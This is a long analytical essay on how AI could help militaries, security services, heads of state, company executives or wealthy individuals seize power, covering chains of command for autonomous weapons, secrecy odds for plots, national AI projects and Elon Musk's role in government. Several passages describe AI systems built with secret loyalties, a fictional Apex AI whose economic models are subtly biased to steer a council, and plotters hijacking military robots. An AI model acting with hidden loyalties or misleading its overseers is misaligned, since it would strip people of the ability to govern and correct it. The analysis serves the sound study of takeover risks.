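The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is a reason to doubt that this would work. The rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can hardly monopolise information in a modern country. Officers would have to trust an AI adviser more than their own president speaking live, which seems unlikely now but might not after years of good advice. An army could protect itself fairly cheaply by taking advice from several companies' systems, since plotters would then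 have to corrupt all of them or explain why the systems disagreed.

### Why automation may favour the head of state

The opposing view is that automation will weaken generals and strengthen the leaders they serve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an automated army could come under the control of a country's enemies, people at the companies that built it, or those already in political power, but it does not single out officers.

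Paine explains in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a dictator needs an army to defeat popular uprisings, but that the same army can overthrow him or stand aside during an uprising. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because they might stand aside, since such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little motive to save the ruler. An army of machines that obeyed only the dictator would remove both risks.

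*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, describes how the public benefits from this dependence. A government can't do too much harm to the people it recruits its soldiers and police from, because those forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Automation would weaken both that check and the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders.

Replacing troops with machines would also make generals easier to dismiss. A general's power comes from the people who obey him, so a president may hesitate to sack one whose troops might take his side. If the troops were machines, the president could cancel the general's access to them and leave him with no force.

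A president can also openly ask for weapons that obey only him, whereas a general who did so would look like a coup plotter.

This could matter even if the army were only partly automated. A reader commenting on Roff (2016), in *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, pointed out that robots could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs to survive. AI may also let leaders interfere further down the hierarchy. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* discusses the fear that AI will encourage micromanagement and displace mission command, the practice of letting junior officers decide how to achieve a goal.

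Recent history supports this view. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but seem less robust against executive ones. He gave Venezuela and Hungary as countries where elected leaders had removed checks on their own power.

A weakness of this argument is that it assumes the head of state really controls the machines. No president can inspect the software in thousands of drones. Somebody has to set the permissions, test the updates and hold the codes, and that person might keep final control for himself. Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts that people will move from fighting to maintaining, refining and training the machines. These people would be fewer than today's soldiers and probably harder to replace.

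Generals can foresee that automation may make them dispensable. They advise on which weapons to buy, and have an interest in machines controlled through the normal chain of command. If they failed to secure that control, some might prefer to seize power before they could be replaced. The danger from officers may therefore be greatest partway through automation, when they command useful machines and the head of state still depends on them.

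### Whom the machines obey

The design of the chain of command could settle much of this argument in advance.

| Who controls the machines | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state alone | The head of state | Nobody can refuse an illegal order |
| Each commander, for his own unit | Senior officers | A commander no longer needs his soldiers' consent |
| Several senior officials, who must agree | No single person | Decisions may be slow, and the officials could conspire |
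| The usual hierarchy, but the machines refuse illegal orders | Courts and the legislature | The authorities may disagree about what is legal |
| Technical staff or a supplier, who can override everyone | Whoever holds the override | Commanders may not know that it exists |

Armed forces now treat weapons as tools and hold the human operator responsible for obeying the law. Davidson thinks this makes sense while AI does limited tasks, but would be a serious mistake for autonomous soldiers. If every machine obeys the person above it and the chain ends with the president, the army will carry out a president's illegal orders. If the machines obey only their local commander, that commander has the same power on a smaller scale.

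Forethought recommends that no individual be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the usual hierarchy, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Sending orders through the hierarchy helps only if people still hold those posts. If AI replaced the colonels and majors, an order could pass down the hierarchy without reaching anyone who might refuse it.

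Designers also have to decide what machines should do when they receive conflicting orders. Having them stop would reduce the risk of a civil war, but it would also help a small group of plotters, who need most of the army to do nothing.

### Military AI by late 2026

No army is close to replacing its soldiers with autonomous weapons, but Palladium reports that both sides in the Ukraine war have used fully autonomous drones, and that these have killed soldiers. Most drones still need a link to an operator. Because jamming is so common, both armies now connect some of their drones to the operator by fibre-optic cable, which limits their range. A drone that can finish its attack without a signal avoids both the jamming and the range limit, so both armies have a strong incentive to make their drones more autonomous.

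Drones can hit vehicles, but they are still far from being able to guard a ministry or control a crowd. Many Ukrainian units also buy or adapt their own drones, which spreads control among commanders instead of concentrating it in the president's office.

The United States has adopted AI advice faster than autonomous weapons. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which first offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian personnel. It later announced that it would add other companies' models, which makes it less likely to depend on a single model for advice. In 2023, the Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. Autonomous weapons were also one of the two uses of AI at issue in its dispute with Anthropic.

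China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as their target for major military automation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). China displayed robot dogs and uncrewed aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade showed little about how well they work or who controls them.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many of these weapons before the armed forces can use them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that the directive is necessary but insufficient, because it reflects an assessment of AI that is three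 to five years old.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a weapon somebody could switch off would not count. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

These rules are meant to prevent accidents and escalation in war, and do little to prevent a coup. A general who turned drones on his own government could satisfy them, because a human would still be exercising judgment over the use of force. To stop him, a rule would have to specify how many people must agree to an order and who may refuse it.

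### The purges in China's army

In January 2026, China announced investigations of two of its top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported in August that their removal left two active members on a commission that once had seven. The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who helps oversee discipline in the army. Zhang Shengmin joined the party's Politburo in October, at a meeting that also confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

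The official explanation is partly corruption. According to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026), the state news agency said the two cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money". But the army's official newspaper also accused the two men of undermining the party's absolute leadership over the military. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the campaign first targeted corruption, including in purchases for the missile force, and then became more political.

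Zhang Youxia's father was a close friend of Xi's father, and Zhang had long seemed Xi's closest ally in the army. If Xi did come to doubt Zhang's loyalty, even decades of family friendship were not enough to reassure him.

The purges are only indirect evidence of fear. No public evidence shows that either general was planning a coup. Xi removed both without visible resistance, which suggests that China's officers are weak compared with a leader who controls the party. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, rejects the view that the purges have concentrated power in Xi's hands.

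Xi seems willing to give up some military competence for loyalty. Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Ruby Osman, a China analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, told The Straits Times that upheaval on this scale would probably cause problems for an operation as complex as an invasion of Taiwan. She thought Xi saw short-term disruption as worth accepting for discipline and readiness later.

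A leader who thinks this way might accept poorly tested military AI if he believed it was loyal. His officers would be in a weak position to object. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts. Unlike soldiers, obedient AI would not need lectures on party discipline. In November, the army sent out a team that gave 37 such lectures and reached more than 101,000 people directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

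Corruption may slow a leader's adoption of robots, however. If he can't trust his officers to buy missiles honestly, he has good reason to worry about who would buy the robots and set up their software.

### Security services

Intelligence agencies and secret police, which seldom have many troops, get their power from knowing what other people are planning and deciding what the leader hears about it.

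AI could make security services better at both surveillance and secrecy. East Germany's Stasi employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. An agency with capable AI might read far more messages with a few hundred staff, and a smaller staff would make an unauthorised operation easier to hide. Intelligence agencies also have a plausible reason to get the best hacking models early and keep the models' capabilities secret.

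Security services have escaped political control before. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in 1972. Presidents were reluctant to dismiss him, partly because of what his files might contain. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. Hoover never tried to become president, and had little need to, since he could already protect his position and harm his opponents.

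Security chiefs who tried to gain more power have often needed the army's support. After Stalin died in 1953, Lavrenty Beria controlled the Soviet police and security services, but his rivals had army officers arrest him within four months. In 1991, the head of the KGB helped lead a failed coup.

South Korea shows both outcomes. In October 1979, the head of its intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee, and the army arrested him within hours. General Chun Doo-hwan ran the military's security service, which investigated the killing. In December, he had the army's chief of staff arrested over it, with help from troops his allies commanded. He became president the following year. Kim had access to the president, but Chun could investigate his superiors and had allies who commanded troops.

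An automated army could remove the need for such friends. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president uses superior cyber capabilities to take over the military's robots. An intelligence chief might be better placed than a president to do this, because his agency would probably operate those capabilities and could also be protecting the robots from foreign hackers. The attack would still be very difficult, and it is impossible until armies depend on such robots. Until then, a security service is more likely to escape politicians' control than to govern openly.

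AI might also shift power from the security service to the head of state. A leader whose own AI could search the raw intelligence would no longer depend on a security chief's summary of it. But the leader would have to be sure that the service had not chosen what the AI could see, and most leaders would ask that same service to check.

Outsiders would find it even harder to know what a service was doing. The public learned about COINTELPRO because activists broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and stole its paper files. An AI system might keep much better records of every search and who ordered it, but those records would restrain the service only if a court or legislature could read them without the service's permission.

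## Small coalitions of officials and company executives

The executives of a frontier AI company have the models and the people who know how to train them, and government officials have legal authority, police and soldiers. The two groups could combine these resources, much as Chun Doo-hwan combined his legal authority with his allies' troops.

Officials and executives who work together would also remove a check on each other. Officials could arrest a company chief who plotted alone or cut off his data centres, and companies could refuse to supply AI to a president who plotted without them.

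Such a partnership could begin as ordinary deal-making. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined AI companies, chip suppliers and their governments pulling ahead of everyone else. Each might then give another what it wanted in return for freedom to pursue its own plans.

In the earlier illustrative figures, a president acting alone had a 0.9% chance of seizing power with AI, and a company leader had a 0.3% chance. Suppose that together they would have a 35% chance of decisive access to AI and a 60% chance of succeeding if they tried. Both must be willing to try, and if the president is 20% likely to be willing, the company leader is 5% likely, and they decide independently, the chance that both are willing is 1%. The coalition's chance of seizing power is then about 0.2%, lower than for either of them alone.

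But people rarely make such decisions independently. An executive who would never start a plot might join one backed by the president, especially if he thought he was helping the lawful government. With these figures, the coalition is more likely than the president acting alone if a company leader would accept a willing president's proposal more than about 21% of the time. A president can offer contracts, threaten penalties, and ask more than one company.

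### How many people can keep a secret

A coalition that plans something illegal also has to keep it secret. Suppose each participant has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, by confessing, talking carelessly or leaving evidence. If these risks are independent, the chance that a plot with n participants stays secret is 0.9^n. The last column of this table drops the assumption of independence.

| People in the plot | Chance of secrecy if risks are independent | Chance of secrecy if half of all groups are unusually loyal |
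|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

If a plot needed 50 people and AI could do the work of 45 of them, its chance of staying secret would rise from about 0.5% to 59%. Cutting the group from five people to one would raise it only to 90%. So once AI does most of the work, a plotter gives up fairly little secrecy by adding a partner or two, who may bring access to an army or a frontier AI model.

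AI systems might also expose a plot if their developers had trained them to report crimes. Thousands of copies of one model would probably react similarly, so they count as roughly one extra participant. If the model and each of the five people using it independently had a 10% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret 53% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption because plotters choose people they trust. In the table's last column, half the groups consist of loyalists who each have a 1% chance of exposing the plot, and the other half consist of people who each have a 19% chance. The average is still 10%, but a group of fifty is now about sixty times as likely to keep the secret. The July 1944 plot to kill Hitler involved dozens of officers and civilians. The Gestapo had arrested some of them before the attack but did not prevent the bombing.

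Other complications make secrecy harder. If the 10% risk applies to each year, five people have a 21% chance of keeping a secret for three years. People who refuse to join also learn about the plot. If one person in five would agree, a plotter would have to approach about 25 people to find five partners. The chance that none of the 25 exposed him would be about 7%. After one arrest, the others may race to confess.

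Secrecy matters much less if officials and executives can work together openly and lawfully until very late.

### A single national project

A national AI project, the setting people discuss most, would give them a lawful reason to do so. The government would merge or take over the leading companies' work to build the most capable AI under one organisation. As the earlier comparison of actors showed, this could make a president much more likely to seize power even if his ambitions did not change.

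Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralising Western AGI development in one project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose a secret loyalty. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, partly because the president would have less attention to give each of them.

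A well-designed project could avoid some of this. The government could limit it to the basic training and safety testing of models, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought worries that these rules would depend on policy, so a powerful project could ignore them or persuade the government to drop them. A company, by contrast, shares its AI because it would otherwise lose customers to a rival.

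Supporters of centralisation mostly argue that it would improve security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that cultural and economic factors prevent AI companies from adopting the security that superintelligence would require. It also warns that the government can't add this at the last minute, because important infrastructure takes years to build. A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies do, and could use the government's best protection.

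Competition between American companies gives each a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would also end that race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from the concern that private companies now do most AI development with little oversight.

Forethought accepts that both benefits are possible but doubts that they are large. A single project would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because rivals examine each other's systems. China might respond to an American project by centralising its own AI development, which could make the international race worse.

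Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it considers the question very unclear. It thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. That seems right, although a badly run project is harder to correct when nobody else has comparable AI.

Forethought disagrees with people who think a single project is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one company. It argues that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their costs with half the revenue. The government could also be heavily involved through contracts, as it is with weapons manufacturers.

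Forethought's preferences change if the first project to build AI that matches people at most work would go on to govern much of the world. *AGI and World Government* argues that a coalition of democratic countries should then run the project, under a temporary agreement that gives each country a fixed share of the votes. This would add partners who do not answer to the American president, but they would need enough technical access to notice if the Americans were misleading them.

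### Two fictional councils

Two scenarios show how a coalition of officials and executives might come to hold power without having planned to.

In one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

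The next month, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders support this in return for concessions, including places in the project. The committee grows to between five and ten executives and between five and ten officials, including the president.

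Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Unlike the chief executive in the group's other story, they don't act on it, partly because they fear that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them. The committee then makes plotting harder by requiring all its members to approve any change to the AI's rules and letting each member read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI. Before the 2028 election, the members give both main parties equal access to AI advice, partly because somebody might otherwise tell the public.

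These rules protect the members from each other much better than they protect the public, because members who agreed could still use the AI against everyone else. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or ends democracy, perhaps after some members purge others. Congress would have a better chance of intervening if the committee were split, because the AI would not then be working for only one side.

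The AI Futures Project does not recommend this arrangement. In July 2026, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The other scenario comes from 80,000 Hours. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and competitors in the United States and China follow within months. The American government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

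By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another company, Paradox AI, because together they would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president drops the idea. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards Apex, but less advanced AI can't detect the bias. By 2035, executives at Apex and Paradox could take over the council openly, but they don't need to.

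Apex never has a majority of the council's votes, but it wins because the other six members depend on its AI to tell them what they are voting on. Shared logs like those in *AI 2027* would not have helped them much, since they would have used Apex's AI to read them. Advice from several companies' AI systems could protect an army, but a council that has merged the companies would find it hard to get such advice.

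### Whether the partners could trust each other

Forethought points out that after a coup, AI could replace even the leader's closest allies, so anyone invited to join has reason to ask what would stop the strongest partner from discarding them.

Suppose an official values his present position at 4 and a share of power after a coup at 10. He values the outcome at 0 if the coup fails, or if it succeeds and his partner then discards him. If the coup has a 60% chance of success, he should join only if he thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that his partner will keep him on.

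Fear of being discarded deters him less if the coup would go ahead without him. If refusing would leave him with a payoff of only 1, a one in six chance of being kept on would be enough to make joining worthwhile. His choice depends heavily on what he expects the others to do, as it does for officers choosing sides in a military coup.

If an executive promised a general a place in the new government, the promise would not reassure him much. The doubts that Patell and Guest raise about a country's promises of restraint apply here too. They add that penalties that look large today may be trivial to whoever becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

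The partners could try to build the promise into the AI, for example by training it to act only on orders that they all approved. This could make a coalition far more stable than past ones. But the official would have to trust the executive's engineers to build the AI honestly, and the executive would have to trust the official not to arrest him before it was ready. The official has the stronger position at first because he commands the people with guns, but the executive gains the advantage if AI secretly loyal to him replaces them.

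Allies have not always foreseen this. In 1799, Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the five directors who governed France, planned a coup and chose General Napoleon Bonaparte to carry it out. Napoleon pushed him aside within weeks of the coup. Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, expecting to control him. About eighteen months later, Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's close associates, and Papen lost his post as vice-chancellor.

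Nikolai Bukharin helped Stalin defeat his rivals in the 1920s. By 1928, he understood the danger Stalin posed and secretly warned Lev Kamenev, another of Stalin's former allies, but it was too late. Stalin had both men shot in the 1930s. The Soviet leaders who arrested Lavrenty Beria in 1953 acted in time, perhaps because they had seen what happened to Bukharin's generation.

We can't tell from a few famous cases how often allies misjudge each other, and people remember betrayals better than lasting alliances. But Sieyès and Papen were experienced politicians, and the prospect of betrayal did not stop them from joining. Each seems to have thought he would be in control. An executive who supplies the AI and a president who commands the army could easily make the same mistake about each other.

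Many allies of dictators kept their positions for decades because the dictators still needed them. AI could remove that need, so past alliances may make joining a coalition look safer than it would be.

### How closely Washington and the companies are tied

By late 2026, the American government had become a customer, tester and regulator of the AI companies, and had discussed becoming a shareholder. Each of these ties could help one side restrain the other or give both a reason to cooperate against everyone else.

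| Tie | How it could work as a check | How it could support a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A company can refuse uses that it thinks are wrong | A company that needs the contract may do as the president asks |
| Model testing | Officials learn what a company's AI can do | A few officials learn of new capabilities before anyone else |
| Shares in companies | The government can demand information | The government earns more if the companies face fewer limits |
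| Staff moves | Former officials know what to look for | Officials may go easy on a future employer |

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a $200 million ceiling, which is small for companies of this size. Because the other three companies did not join Anthropic's refusal, the contracts did little to restrain the executive branch.

Testing has expanded quickly. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. According to Fortune (2026), staff at leading AI companies later asked for government-backed rules that would bind every company at once, because no company could credibly slow down alone.

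Testing looks more like a check than any other tie between the government and AI companies, because it gives outsiders a chance to find a dangerous capability or a secret loyalty in a company's model. It would be a stronger check if Congress also saw the results. If only the White House sees them, testing does not restrain a president who is working with the company.

Government shares in AI companies were still only a proposal in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman first suggested to the administration in 2025 that companies donate shares to a public fund, which would pay its returns to citizens, according to Quartz. In June 2026, Trump said that the public could become "a partner" in the companies (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). By early July, OpenAI had offered a 5% stake and was in early talks (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed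 a stake with the White House (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

A government that tests a company's models, buys them for its army and owns part of the company has several reasons to want it to succeed. Buntz (2026) draws attention to this combination of roles in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The combination would matter more if the administration held shares in one company and regulated its rivals. A 5% stake would not give the government control of OpenAI, though, and a fund that paid citizens would spread some of the wealth.

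People also move between government and AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had designed and run the government's tests of advanced models, joined the same committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Financial News (2026) reported that he remains a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department but will take no part in its work on OpenAI.

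Christiano's appointment gives the OpenAI Foundation's board a member who knows how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but he is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. The appointment has also led to suspicion that AI companies recruit such people to influence regulation, though a single case is weak evidence for that. The larger risk is that the few people able to judge frontier AI all come to know and depend on each other.

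The closest thing to a joint project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it brings together national laboratories, companies, universities and security sites to speed up AI development and use, and the administration compared its scale to the Apollo programme. It does not merge the frontier companies or put their models under one council.

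Some influential people expect the government to go further. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that momentum was with those who want to nationalise AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has warned against nationalisation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) supports it in some circumstances, so that AI could serve democratic values instead of profit. Schneier and Sanders had earlier warned about what a president could do with an automated civil service, and a nationalised AI company would also need strong protection from the president.

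So far, the government and the AI companies look more like bargaining parties than a coalition. The government has fought Anthropic in court and ordered it to withdraw two models, and it deals separately with several competing companies. If one company made a secret arrangement with the president, a rival could still expose it. But the president would not need every company to agree to such an arrangement, and he can already tell from the Pentagon dispute which ones are less likely to refuse.

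## Wealthy individuals, political movements and other companies

Most rich people, businesses and political groups have neither a frontier model nor the authority of a state. To gain power with AI, they would first need access to a powerful model or to a government that uses one.

| Route | What it gives | Rough cost | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a developer or its computing power | Control of a model and its training, or chips to run one | Hundreds of billions of dollars for a developer, or billions a month for chips | Founders' voting rights, staff who leave, regulators |
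| Buying influence over a government | Some use of the state's authority, data and contracts | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Voters, rival donors, politicians who change their minds |
| Building on an open-weight model | A model that nobody else can monitor or switch off | Mostly the cost of chips | Everyone has the same model, and better ones exist |
| Stealing a model | A frontier model without its safeguards | Little money, but rare skill or a willing insider | Security, chips, the developer's next model |

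### Buying a developer or its chips

Someone who bought a frontier developer would get everything its current leaders have. The Next Web (2026) reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 in a share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the valuation was hardly a market price. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

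The strongest developers are harder to buy, even for someone with enough money. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but its board refused. Anthropic's founders would keep control of most shareholder votes after its planned share sale. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that only one of the company's five classes of stock is for sale.

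Money and chips have not been enough to put Elon Musk's xAI level with the three leading developers. Musk has enough chips to supply one of the best developers, but he rents them to Anthropic, a competitor of his own AI business. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, for computing power once SpaceX has delivered all of it. Musk's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

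The deal gives Musk some leverage over Anthropic. But neither side can give notice before January 2027, and Anthropic would then have until at least early April to find other suppliers.

### Downloading or stealing a model

An outsider who can't buy an AI developer can download an open-weight model and retrain it to obey him. Such models are a few months behind the best private ones. His opponents can download the same model, so his advantage would have to come from running more copies of it.

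Capable AI would favour the rich by making it easier to turn money into labour. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this is hard with human workers, because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate in very large numbers. A billionaire with capable AI would mostly need more chips to get more labour. He could then use that labour to earn more money or gain influence, which would strengthen the link between wealth and power.

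Suppose an AI worker as capable as a skilled employee cost $10,000 a year to run. Someone with $1 trillion could run a million of them for a year with 1% of their fortune, while a political group with $10 million could run a thousand. The trillionaire's workforce could build businesses, write propaganda and search for flaws in software, but it couldn't arrest anyone. A government could also run a larger workforce on better models. Open-weight models therefore seem more likely to make rich people more influential than to let one of them seize a country.

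Stealing a private model would remove the delay. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief might have the best chance of success with help from a disloyal employee. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury later convicted him. He had begun copying files more than a year before Google found out.

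But a thief gets only one version of the model, and the developer may have a better one within months. The thief also has to run it on thousands of chips without the data centre's owner noticing. A government with its own data centres could run the model much more easily than a private group could, so theft probably helps states more.

### What Elon Musk controls

Musk is hard to place among these actors because he owns an AI developer and has also tried to gain influence over a government. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) called him the world's only trillionaire. Through SpaceX, he controls xAI, the social network X and Starlink, a satellite internet service with about 10.3 million subscribers. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) says his special shares carry ten votes each and let him choose most of the board. Before the company went public, he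 held 85.1% of the votes, according to Morningstar.

The American government depends heavily on SpaceX. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reported that in 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security programme. It also flew all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. Starshield, a military version of its satellites, can track targets.

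In 2022, Musk stopped a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships by refusing Ukraine's request to extend Starlink's satellite coverage to Crimea. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not his concern was justified, he made, as a private citizen, a decision that governments normally make.

Elon Musk's companies give him an audience, communications, chips and an AI model, and no other private individual has all four. His AI may be the weakest of these assets. xAI used the least computing power of the five developers Epoch AI compared, and its Grok was the least persuasive model in the political experiments by Chen and colleagues.

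### The Department of Government Efficiency

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump. On the first day of his second term, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led as a temporary adviser. Musk said the work was needed mainly because government spending would bankrupt the country and because unelected officials had become a fourth branch of government that could block what voters had chosen.

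DOGE cancelled contracts, pressed employees to resign and helped close USAID, the foreign aid agency. Schneier and Sanders cited a Washington Post report that DOGE had begun to feed sensitive government data into AI programs to find spending to cut. They warned that AI companies are vulnerable to pressure from politicians and have an interest in pleasing them. Musk helped run the government while owning an AI company that could sell to it.

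Musk's authority depended on the president. The White House told a court that Musk was only an adviser and could not make government decisions himself, although agencies often acted as if he could. In March 2025, after complaints from cabinet members, Trump told them that they, not Musk, were in charge of staff cuts.

Musk left the government at the end of May and attacked the president's main tax and spending bill because it would increase the deficit. Trump, who had just withdrawn his nomination of Musk's associate Jared Isaacman to run NASA, threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then took this back within hours. In July, he announced a new political party, but little came of it.

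Trump and Musk later reconciled. Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science in October 2026, and by then Musk was again the largest known donor to the Republican Party.

### Whether Musk captured the state or the state discarded him

Some of this looks like a wealthy individual capturing a government. After paying for much of a campaign, Musk gained influence over agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. DOGE made cuts at the road safety agency that oversees Tesla's driver-assistance systems. His team also got access to data that no ordinary contractor could have collected.

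The way Musk's time in government ended fits better with the view that he had not captured the state. Trump took back Musk's authority without needing troops or a court order, and Congress passed the bill that Musk opposed. If Musk had captured the state, he should have been able to stop at least one of these.

But Trump could give up Musk's advice much more easily than his rockets. A government review that summer reportedly found that most of SpaceX's contracts were too important to cancel. In September 2025, less than four months after the quarrel, xAI agreed to let federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents each over 18 months. The president could withdraw the authority Musk had gained through his donations, but Musk kept the bargaining power he had through his companies. The episode looks more like a bargain between two powerful people than Musk's capture of the government, and the president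 had the stronger position.

AI played only a small part in DOGE. DOGE's power came mostly from people with official passwords and from the president's support, both of which could be withdrawn. If a future ally of a president replaced many civil servants with his own company's AI, dismissing him might not end his power. The government would also have to remove his systems and make sure that none still in use was secretly loyal to him.

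Musk's later spending shows that even a record sum does not guarantee victory. He said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending, but *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that he gave $486 million for the midterms, nearly $200 million more than in 2024. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that more than $200 million of it went into the Texas Senate race. The Democrat, James Talarico, won anyway, and his party took both chambers of Congress.

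The defeat cost Musk only about 0.05% of a $1 trillion fortune, so he could afford to try again many times. *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted an expert on political spending who thought that such donations set a party's agenda even when its candidates lose. But backing the losing side may hurt him more than losing the money. *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Democrats were preparing to examine his work at DOGE and his companies, which do billions of dollars of business with the government. In December, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) described his alliance with Trump as frayed again.

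### Palantir and other companies that install AI

A company can also become important to a government by installing AI that others have trained. The best-known example is Palantir, which sells software that combines an organisation's data and lets its staff and AI models act on them. Google gave up work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over much of it. In August 2025, the US Army agreed terms that let it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has paid the company about $30 million for a system that helps it choose and track people for deportation.

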